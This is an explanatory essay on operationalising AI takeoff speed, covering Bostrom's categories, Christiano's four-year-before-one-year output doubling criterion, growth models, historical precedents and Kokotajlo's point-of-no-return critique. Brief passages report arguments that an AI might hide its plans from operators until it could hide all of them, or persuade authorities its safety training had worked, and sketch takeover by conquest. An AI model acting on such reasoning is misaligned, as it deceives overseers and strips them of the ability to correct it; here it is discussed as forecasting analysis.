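# Defining slow and continuous AI takeoff so that forecasts can be checked

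## What takeoff claims say and what makes one checkable

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having a dominant one. The argument over its speed goes back to the 2000s, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed whether a single machine could overtake the rest of the world almost overnight. Researchers still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow or fast, partly because they use those words differently. Two people who both expect a "slow" takeoff may have quite different worlds in mind. Before anyone can compare their forecasts with events, someone has to operationalise the claim, which means restating it so that a named measurement can show whether it is true or false.

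### Bostrom's three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The ranges correspond to what people could do in the meantime. Governments could respond to a takeoff that lasted decades, and engineers could test each more powerful system before building the next. If the takeoff lasted only a few hours, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whichever project was ahead.

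Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and he reasoned from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Growth is faster when optimisation power is higher or recalcitrance is lower. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once machines reached human level, at first because success would attract money and later because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. These two concepts are useful for sorting arguments, but Bostrom gave them no units, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show that recalcitrance had halved.

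Both ends of Bostrom's interval, human-level AI and superintelligence, are hard to date. Machine abilities are uneven. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic and chess long before they could describe a photograph, so there is no obvious day on which AI as a whole "reaches human level". Bostrom's book also has two different bars for superintelligence. A system might greatly outperform individual people in virtually all fields, or it might outdo all of present-day humanity working together, which he called strong superintelligence. Years could separate the two. It is also unclear whether the bar stays where it was when he wrote or rises as people and rival machines improve. If it rises, competitors who keep pace could postpone superintelligence indefinitely, however capable the leading system became. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from AI Impacts,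 a research group that studies the future of AI, repeats Bostrom's three ranges and calls the criteria for takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also measure takeoff from near-human-level AI, but they offer a choice of end points: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. For them a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and five years are therefore both moderate on Bostrom's scale, but on theirs the first is fast and the second is slow. It is unclear where a takeoff of three weeks would fall on Bostrom's scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two end points could also be far apart, because firms and regulators may need years to hand over work that machines can already do.

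### Four properties under one word

When people call AI takeoff "slow" or "fast", they conflate at least four properties: how long it lasts, how smooth it is, how far one project pulls ahead of the others, and how it affects the economy.

The early debate was mostly about how far a single project could get ahead of the others. In the scenario that Yudkowsky called "foom", one AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He first described the AI rewriting itself into better and better versions, but later said that the scenario did not depend on this. Hanson expected many projects to advance together with none of them far ahead, so people called his view "slow". Yet he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, far faster than any growth on record. Eric Drexler, an engineer, also doubted that a single AI would take the lead. He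 expected a collection of separate AI services, each better at its task than any all-purpose system of the time, and he saw self-improvement as something the research community as a whole already does gradually.

A continuous takeoff is AI development that stays roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, whatever its speed. The opposite is a takeoff with a large discontinuity, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures by how many years of progress at past rates one advance delivers at once. Whether an event counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on which past trend a forecaster extrapolates. Someone who projected the eighteenth century's rate of technical progress into the nineteenth would have missed the Industrial Revolution, while someone who saw history as a series of growth phases, each faster than the last, might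 have allowed for it.

Some definitions use economic measures. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of world economic activity, which avoids having to decide when a machine is "human-level". He also allowed for measures of time other than the calendar, such as a clock that runs faster when the economy grows faster. But economic effects can diverge from technical progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and observes that the AI part may be barely noticeable until it is about to take over. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is then 3.1 per cent in the first year, 4.4 per cent in the fifth, 30 per cent in the tenth and 75 per cent in the thirteenth. The AI sector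 grows at the same rate throughout, but national accounts would show little change for the first few years and then a sharp acceleration.

### Smooth and still very quick

A single curve is enough to separate smoothness from duration. Let *s* be the share of the world's productive work that AI does, and let it follow the S-shaped logistic curve

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kt*))

where *t* is time, counted from the moment the share reaches one half, and *k* sets the pace. The share climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in about 4.4/*k* units of time. With *k* equal to 1 per year, that takes 4.4 years. With *k* equal to 1 per day, it takes 4.4 days. Neither version contains a jump; they are the same curve on different time axes. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every millimetre and would still be a terrible place to ski. The essay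 is about a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher who expected AI to advance without any sudden leap and nevertheless to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs to all of them in about three years.

The four-day version is mathematically continuous, but that does not determine whether it would be a continuous takeoff in the forecasting sense. Ten days before the midpoint, AI would have been doing about 0.005 per cent of the work. An observer with hourly figures could have seen the share multiply by 2.7 each day and projected the rest of the takeoff, but one with annual figures would have seen AI go from doing almost none of the work to almost all of it between two readings. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky makes a version of this objection. He grants that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, but denies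 that it must look gradual as it happens.

Many writers call a takeoff "slow" when they mean that it is smooth. In a smooth takeoff, weaker AI systems speed up the research that leads to stronger ones, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only near the end. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, concludes that a "slow" takeoff may well reach powerful AI earlier than a "fast" one. He expects the word "slow" to mislead policymakers into thinking they have more time, and he recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. One reader agreed that the terms were confusing and added that he had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve.

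The dispute over definitions matters in practice because people want to know whether they will have warning and time to react. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the usual reason to hope for a slow takeoff, which is that developers could correct a faulty safety method before systems became much more powerful. That depends on duration, since a four-day takeoff would leave too little time for corrections even if progress were smooth. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* focuses more on economic effects. If AI had already disrupted economies and daily life before any system exceeded human abilities, people would at least know that something was happening. The essay considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well, though not unambiguously safer. Expectations about takeoff also affect what people work on today. If one project will control the whole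 process, the technical details have to be right in advance. For people who expect a slower takeoff, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* instead recommends putting more of their effort into the capacity to steer governments and companies.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic criteria usually use doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. At a steady growth rate *g* per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

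| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy has recently been close to the top row. CeSIA suggests that a slow takeoff might involve growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year before a further acceleration, so output would double in about seven years or less even in the "slow" case. An economy that doubled every three months, in the spirit of Hanson's argument, would be sixteen times as large after a year.

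Criteria for takeoff have to work for uneven growth, because real growth is uneven. Growth of 10, 15, 20 and 30 per cent in four successive years averages almost 19 per cent a year but compounds to 97 per cent, just short of a doubling. Such near misses could matter for the criterion that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year.

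### What a checkable claim needs

The statement that AI will transform the economy gradually is hard to check because its author could claim to have been right in almost any future short of catastrophe. A related claim that could be checked is "Inflation-adjusted world output, as reported by the World Bank, will grow by at least 10 per cent in some calendar year before 2036."

This version specifies a measured quantity and adjusts it for inflation, because prices can rise by 10 per cent while production stays the same. It also specifies a data source, so that two people with different estimates of world output cannot both claim to be right. The threshold settles what counts as transformation. Without the date, the claim could come true but never fail, because the forecaster could always ask for more time.

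The sentence still lacks rules for some possible outcomes. The World Bank might publish 10.1 per cent and revise it to 9.8 a year later, or stop publishing the figure altogether. A rebound from a war or a pandemic might push growth above the threshold without any contribution from AI. The question's writer has to decide how to treat such cases beforehand, while nobody knows whom the decision will favour. The rules must also allow for people who expect neither a slow nor a fast takeoff. Some sceptics think growth will never come close to 30 per cent a year, with or without advanced AI, and a question whose only answers are "slow" and "fast" leaves out their view.

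Last, the rival views have to give the outcome different probabilities. Takeoff arguments fail this requirement more often than any other. Both camps may expect the next two years to look much the same, and then we can't use those years to decide between them. A camp that gives no probability creates a similar problem, because nobody can say how much an event should count against its view.

Suppose that people who expect a smooth takeoff give the World Bank claim a 50 per cent chance, and people who expect the economy to look ordinary until a sudden leap give it 10 per cent. If the claim comes true, the outcome was five times as probable under the smooth view as under the sharp one. Anyone's odds between the two views should shift by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, so even odds would become five to one in favour of the smooth view. When the ratio is close to one, even a dramatic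 outcome is little evidence for either view.

A "no" to the same question would be weaker evidence than a "yes". The probability of a "no" was 90 per cent on the sharp view and 50 per cent on the smooth view, so the odds would move towards the sharp view by a factor of only 1.8. Sceptics who had put the chance of such growth at 1 per cent would gain slightly more support than either view.

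## World output doubling in four years before it doubles in one

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, published in February 2018, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added the condition that output should double over eight years before it doubles over two, and likewise for other pairs of intervals in the ratio of four to one. He chose output as a barometer for the many effects of incredibly powerful AI, including large military advantages, because much faster growth is one of the simplest to observe.

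Christiano expected slow takeoff because he thought people would have very powerful AI before they had incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might not double the economy in a year, but they could raise annual growth to perhaps 50 per cent. He guessed that years would separate the two stages, rather than months or decades. If annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, and later to 100 per cent, output will double in four years before it doubles in one only if the 50 per cent stage lasts about eighteen months or more. A two-year gap would therefore count as slow takeoff, but a one-year gap would not.

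The argument depends on a worse version of a technology being easier to build than a better one, and on a slightly worse version of very advanced AI having almost as large an effect. Christiano thought this pattern had usually held in the past, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. If it holds for AI, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already disrupted. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of 30 per cent growth in between.

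Yudkowsky accepted the first assumption but rejected the second in a running commentary on the essay, included in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, broke the trend in playing strength even though it added little to existing AI technology. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. He argued that incentives can also change abruptly, since an AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would wait to act until it could hide all of them. He also expected regulation to keep intermediate systems from spreading through the economy in time. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval causes nearly all the delay.

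Christiano's essay had already responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that usefulness should rise more steadily in AI, because developers will try to make every system as useful as they can, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that this only shows that the two cases differ and gives no reason to expect a particular curve. His point about regulation is harder to answer, because output could stay on trend until very late even if AI improved smoothly and GDP captured everything it did.

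### What the wording leaves open

The criterion is informative only if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, which is how AI Impacts applied it. Without that requirement, if output never falls, any year in which it doubles would satisfy the criterion, because output also doubles over the four years ending with that year. One early reader of the essay therefore took the criterion to be true by definition. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles during 2040. It more than doubles between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040, but that interval includes the 2040 doubling. The last interval that can count covers 2036 to 2039, when output rises by less than 13 per cent, so the takeoff is fast.

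The intervals can start on any day, which matters once the growth rate changes within a year. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in the first half of 2040, by 60 per cent in each of the next two half-years, and by 10 per cent in the second half of 2041. Output doubles in neither calendar year, rising by 65 per cent in 2040 and 76 per cent in 2041, but it rises by 156 per cent between July 2040 and July 2041. Someone with only annual figures would miss this one-year doubling.

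Christiano introduced the companion condition, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, with the word "similarly", but one condition can hold when the other fails. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year for a long time, and then by 40, 45 and 100 per cent in successive years. The 40 and 45 per cent years together make a two-year doubling with no eight-year doubling before it, so the companion condition fails. The main condition holds, because output more than doubled over the four years before the 100 per cent year. At longer intervals, any future four-year doubling will come after a sixteen-year doubling, because one has already happened. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) puts world output at $5.4 trillion in 1950 and $10.8 trillion in 1965, in 1990 dollars and without De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods.

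Christiano's definition covers only slow takeoff. It makes more sense to reserve "fast" for a one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it, which is how Christiano used the word in later comments. If "fast" simply meant "not slow", as the contrast invites readers to assume, a future in which output never doubles within four years would count as a fast takeoff. Under Christiano's usage, permanent ordinary growth is neither slow nor fast. A world in which output doubles in four years but never in one is harder to classify. Most people would call it slow, but the definition refers to a first one-year doubling, which never happens in that world.

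Christiano gave probabilities of roughly 10 to 20 per cent to other outcomes, such as no singularity, or a single dominant power that halts growth before world output doubles in four years. A 30 per cent chance of fast takeoff therefore leaves less than 70 per cent for slow takeoff.

Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to classify by this criterion. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until everyone dies within seconds, and the economy never passes through a stage of 3,000 per cent growth. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. The takeoff is fast if that counts, but if output means goods and services that people use, production has fallen to zero and the most abrupt takeoff in the debate is neither slow nor fast. Because the criterion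 does not mention AI, an economic recovery could also supply the first one-year doubling, for example if the world rebuilt quickly enough after a war that destroyed more than half of its output.

By October 2026, world output had not yet doubled in either four years or one. Its most recent doubling ran from 2000 to 2019, according to figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). The criterion already limits which forecasts are consistent, because anyone who expects both very short timelines and a slow takeoff has to expect growth to accelerate almost at once. Suppose that the first one-year doubling begins in October 2028. The preceding four years began in October 2024, and output grew by about 3 per cent a year in the first two. For the takeoff to be slow, it would have to grow by 37 per cent a year in the other two. If the one-year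 doubling began in October 2027, output would have to grow by 83 per cent in the single remaining year.

### AI as a substitute for human labour

A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works out how quickly AI would have to grow for takeoff to be fast. The reply appears to be Christiano's own, because its author refers to the probability of fast takeoff that he gave when he first wrote about the criterion. He begins with the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output *Y* is the sum of human output *H* and AI output *A*:

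*Y* = *H* + *A*

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. This takes the total from 2 times human output to 4 times. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only 1/81 as much as people, so the total is just over 1 times human output. With constant human output, the total would grow by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, and even slight growth in human output would bring that to a full doubling. Threefold annual growth in AI output is therefore close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

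The same steps work for any growth rate. Let human output grow by 3 per cent a year and AI output by a factor *g*, and write *a* for the ratio of AI output to human output. Over the next year total output grows by the factor

(1.03 + *ga*) / (1 + *a*)

This factor rises as AI's share rises, and it first reaches 2 when *a* = 0.97 / (*g* − 2). Over the four years up to that moment, total output has grown by the factor

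(1 + *a*) / (1.03⁻⁴ + *ag*⁻⁴)

and the takeoff is slow if this is at least 2.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before | Time since AI output was 1% of human output | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | no one-year doubling | – | – | neither fast nor clearly slow |
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.1-fold | 5.9 years | slow |
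| 3-fold | 49% | 2.2-fold | 4.3 years | slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 1.7-fold | 2.9 years | fast |

The boundary is at *g* of about 3.2, where AI output doubles every seven months. If AI output grows only twofold each year, total output never quite doubles in a year, however large AI becomes, because the human part of the economy in this model always grows by less than a factor of two. Total output does double over four years, and its growth then approaches 100 per cent a year. One participant in the discussion assumed twofold growth because it seemed to match a one-year doubling of GDP.

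A slow takeoff and a fast one can look much alike if they fall close to the boundary. If AI output grows threefold, the whole economy grows by 6, 10, 23 and 52 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If it grows fourfold, the figures are 4, 5, 12 and 36 per cent. Only the first sequence counts as a slow takeoff, but 36 per cent growth in a year would also be far above anything on record, and people could hardly miss the change.

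This similarity matters for reading Christiano's forecasts. He had put fast takeoff at 30 per cent, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports about a third, and in the reply he raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent. Almost all of that probability now lay on worlds quite close to the boundary. His probability for much more abrupt scenarios, which he labelled "teleportation", had kept falling and was below 10 per cent, so the increase alone does not show that he had moved towards Yudkowsky.

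Christiano thought that AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which would put the simple model on the fast side. He expected the real takeoff to be considerably slower than the model implies, mainly because AI and people are complements as well as substitutes. Two inputs are complements when they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. A small change to the model is enough to include this:

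*Y* = (√*H* + √*A*)² = *H* + *A* + 2√(*HA*)

The last term is the extra output from combining people with AI. It makes growth start earlier, because even a small amount of AI makes human work more productive. If AI output grows fourfold a year and human output grows by 3 per cent, total output grows 2.9-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, compared with 1.7-fold in the purely additive model. This changes the takeoff from fast to slow. The boundary between the two moves from about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output to about 6.6-fold. The square roots are only one convenient way to represent complementarity, and a weaker form would move the boundary less.

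Christiano gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that "horizon length" alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. The idea is presumably that AI would handle short tasks much earlier than long ones, so people would still be needed for the long ones. Christiano did not estimate the overall strength of complementarity. Another participant thought it was low enough to ignore, but said he would consider slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind.

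Other obstacles could slow AI down. Doubling research labour would not double research output, because researchers also need computers and large experimental training runs, and because a larger group duplicates more of its own work. Part of AI's recent growth comes from rapid increases in investment, which become harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

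Christiano also described ways takeoff could be faster than the model implies. Few people work on AI research, but almost all advanced AI systems might. If half of AI's output went back into AI research, progress could speed up noticeably once AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. The economic value of an additional AI system may also rise as the systems improve, so their total value could grow faster than their number. Whether takeoff counts as fast may depend on how AI research is valued, since it would make up so much of the work. Christiano expected takeoff to be fast on some plausible measures of output and slow on others. He thought it fairly unlikely to be fast if all AI research were counted at its eventual worth, as well-informed outside accountants might count it.

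### Growth that speeds up with the size of the economy

In the additive model AI output always grows at the same rate, and total growth accelerates only because AI's share increases. Growth theorists have studied another kind of acceleration, in which a larger economy grows faster because it supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. A simple equation for this is

d*Y*/d*t* = *sY*^(1+*b*)

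where *s* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate is *sY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *b* is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and output would become infinite at a finite date *t*₁. Roodman gives the solution, which in this notation is

*Y* = (*sb*(*t*₁ − *t*))^(−1/*b*)

Rearranging it shows that the time left before *t*₁ is *Y*^(−*b*)/(*sb*). Each time output doubles, the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 2^*b*, and so does the time that the next doubling will take. Now take the doubling that lasts exactly one year. The doubling just before it lasted 2^*b* years and ended as the one-year doubling began. The takeoff is slow if that earlier doubling took no more than four years:

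2^*b* ≤ 4, or *b* ≤ 2

The result does not contain the constant *s*, so it does not depend on how large the economy is or when the acceleration happens. The same limit applies to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so under hyperbolic growth this companion condition always agrees with the main one.

Roodman, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of this equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His preferred estimate of *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On the smooth curve with this value, each doubling would take about two thirds as long as the one before, and the three leading up to a one-year doubling would take 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 years. A complete four-year doubling would end about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began. This gap would be two years if *b* were 1, and zero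 if *b* were 2.

The standard error makes a value above 2 look almost impossible, but it only reflects uncertainty within a model that keeps *b* constant throughout history. Roodman's fitted curve also reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. He points out that this would violate the laws of physics, and reads it as a sign that growth could change greatly in either direction. The last two centuries do not fit the pattern well. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 with very little acceleration, and Roodman acknowledges the tension.

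Other analyses of the same history give somewhat different values of *b*. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, which corresponds to *b* near 1. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, which covers the dispute over these data, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous. This evidence favours slow takeoff provided that a single accelerating curve describes the past and continues through the arrival of advanced AI.

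Roodman describes a different fit by Hanson, who treated world output as a sum of exponential terms. Each term was a new mode of growth that was at first too small to notice and later overtook the others, and Hanson suggested that the next mode would double in a matter of days. The additive model of people and AI has the same form with two terms. Takeoff in that model is fast if the new term doubles in less than about seven months, so Hanson's next mode would easily count as fast. A forecaster who relies on long-run history therefore has to decide whether it shows one accelerating curve or several separate modes. Roodman's estimate also describes an economy in which people produce the ideas. If machines produce them and the economy can manufacture more machines, the strength of the feedback may be quite different.

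### The precedent of agriculture

AI Impacts asked in 2020 whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented. The test did not require a model of growth. The researchers took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which came from De Long. For each date, they calculated the number of years, *n*, that output had taken to double, then checked whether any doubling completed before that one began had taken 4*n* years or less. If none had, they counted the later doubling as an exception.

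They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. They were less sure of this second case because the records are sparse. They estimated that a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years at the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC. The two periods are consecutive, and agriculture began around 9000 BC, so they may be better seen as one long acceleration than as two independent precedents.

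Readers can check the later exception by hand using De Long's table. Without the adjustment for new goods, output in 1990 dollars was $1.61 billion in 8000 BC, $2.84 billion in 4000 BC and $5.89 billion in 3000 BC. It grew by a factor of 2.07 in the final millennium, but only 1.76 in the four millennia before. With straight-line interpolation, the previous doubling took about 5,700 years, so the exception was not enormous, with a ratio between successive doublings nearer to six than to four.

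AI Impacts also considered the three centuries after 1300, in which output doubled even though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This case is technically not an exception, because output had doubled over the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery. De Long's table shows a clearer earlier doubling, with output more than doubling between 1000 and 500 BC. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception either, since output doubled in about 76 years after 1800 and the previous doubling had taken about 134. From 3000 BC to AD 2000, the same series contains more than twelve successive doublings and no exception.

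Christiano chose the ratio of four partly with history in mind, and later described it as a threshold set roughly to exceed any plausible historical precedent. When a reader pointed him to the AI Impacts result, he agreed that the threshold probably did not do so. He instead compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times, and said he expected better data to make the ancient accelerations look less abrupt.

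The data are open to revision. De Long estimated ancient output by multiplying population by income per head, but he had no direct measure of world income before 1820. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population had grown faster when incomes were higher, with each extra percentage point of growth associated with $1,165 more income per head. He used this relation to infer earlier incomes from population growth, so the population estimates enter his figures for ancient output twice. Roodman doubts that a relation from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence can be extended to one when most people lived close to it. He also notes that the method gives a rise in average income from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453.

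Population growth accounts for almost all of the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. In De Long's table, population rises from 7 million to 14 million, while income per head rises by about 3 per cent. Most published population series agree, but De Long warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct", and Roodman observes that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. For dates since 10,000 BC, the series De Long used relies on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had "not often" pulled their figures out of the sky. Guinnane (2023) argues that many of the figures are little more than guesses, and that the two often inferred the size of a population from their view of its economy. Growth estimates that start from such figures are partly circular.

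A fairly small error could change the result. If output in 8000 BC was 12 per cent lower than De Long's figure, it had doubled in the 4,000 years before 4000 BC, and the later exception disappears. Roodman's margins of error for ancient population, which he takes from a database built for climate research, are close to 100 per cent at that date. A larger revision might move the exception instead of removing it. De Long mentions one author who put the population around 5000 BC at about eight times the usual estimate. If that author was right about 5000 BC and the other sources were right about 8000 BC, the sudden acceleration happened earlier, with several doublings of less than a thousand years each in place of the one after 4000 BC.

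## Problems with measuring takeoff by GDP, and AI revenue as an alternative

Even perfect statistics on world output might not show what people want to know about takeoff. The decisive events could come before growth accelerates, or regulation could hold growth down until very late. Price indices may miss the largest improvements, and new technology can take years to raise output. Because of these problems, some people have looked for ways to measure AI's own part of the economy, such as the revenue of AI companies.

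### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecasting researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. AI capabilities would cause both that point and faster GDP growth, each after some delay, but he saw no reason to think that the same capabilities would cause both or that the delays would be equally long. Either could therefore come years before the other.

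He gave several ways the point of no return could come first. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but a single copy might be enough to guide a political faction. Building robots and factories takes years, and conquest can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so that economic growth stayed ordinary while military power shifted.

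One objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so growth should accelerate at least somewhat before a point of no return. Kokotajlo answered that growth would accelerate only once AI had automated an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause a point of no return. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, so his answer shows only that the point of no return could come first. He claimed little more than that, and accepted that growth might accelerate first.

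Kokotajlo's main historical analogy is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear whose institutions would spread across the world, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. Kokotajlo concluded from this comparison that events as drastic as the conquests would happen before anyone noticed faster growth.

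One commenter replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39 per cent from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76 per cent from 1700 to 1820. Even the first rate was fast by earlier standards. If it had held from 5000 BC to AD 1000, population would have grown about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. The commenter compared this acceleration to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers becoming sure that something had changed only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo pointed out that world output had grown faster than 0.14 per cent in several earlier centuries, so people could have dismissed the early acceleration as noise or recovery from disasters. But he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

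They also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will presumably accelerate there first. This weakens the analogy further, because an observer in 1700 with good British statistics would have had some warning, even though the world total showed very little.

Kokotajlo proposed defining slow takeoff by what the world is like in the period before the point of no return. By his definition, a takeoff is slower to the extent that people see smaller failures they can learn from, many different AI systems exist, the risks worry a lot of people, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already strange and changing fast. In one of his scenarios all of this happens, but products take years to reach the market. Research then accelerates so sharply that economic growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, with no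 period of 30 per cent growth in between. This takeoff is slow by his definition but fast by Christiano's.

In the opposite scenario, a government seizes the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is so expensive and so heavily restricted that economic output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

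Kokotajlo's definition is much harder to check. None of its five conditions has a threshold, so two people could disagree about whether enough of the world was worried in a given year. He preferred an imprecise definition to a precise one that measured the wrong thing. Forecasters need a precise definition to settle a bet, but if his order of events is right, a bet on GDP will be settled too late to be useful.

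### Regulation and slow adoption

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that economic growth would stay ordinary until the end of the world, partly because he thought regulation limits the economy more than technology does. He argued that most of the cost of better aeroplanes and medical devices comes from satisfying regulators, and that in many places building more houses is illegal, whether people or AI design them. Flawless machine translation would not open borders, because language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration. The company that ends the world might have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

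On this view, cleverness brings economic rewards only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. Yudkowsky's example was digital money. Making e-gold, an earlier currency that had run into the law, 10 per cent better would have achieved nothing, whereas Bitcoin escaped regulators for long enough to become worth a trillion dollars.

Christiano answered that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He expected some jurisdictions to refuse, but thought it unlikely that all would. He also argued that AI could have a large economic effect without every business adopting it. Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so countries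 can all make the same mistake without planning to.

A rough calculation shows how widespread the refusal to adopt AI would have to be. If heavily regulated industries and countries make up half of the world economy and grow by only 3 per cent a year, the other half must grow by 30 per cent a year for world output to double in four years. If only a fifth of the economy is open to AI, that fifth must grow by 53 per cent a year, and if only a tenth is open, by 77 per cent. These rates are extreme, but an AI that could build factories and robots might reach them. Holdouts would also face growing pressure to adopt AI, since a country growing by 3 per cent a year quickly falls behind a neighbour growing by 30 per cent.

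Regulation could therefore delay a four-year doubling considerably, but it could prevent one only if nearly every large economy resisted. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a delay, because he expects lethal AI to follow soon after useful AI. If the interval between them is two years, ordinary delays in approving and adopting products would be enough to keep growth near its trend.

The calculation values everything at starting prices. Rapid growth in the open industries would normally lower their prices, which would reduce their weight in most measures of output.

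### Falling prices and measured output

Real GDP adds up the quantities of many different goods, and statisticians have to choose the prices at which to value them. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) shows how much this choice can matter. An economy produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each costing $1. A new technique then makes brass ten times cheaper, and people buy 15 units of it and the same quantity of apples as before. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36. If this happens within a year, output doubles in that year only when valued at the old prices.

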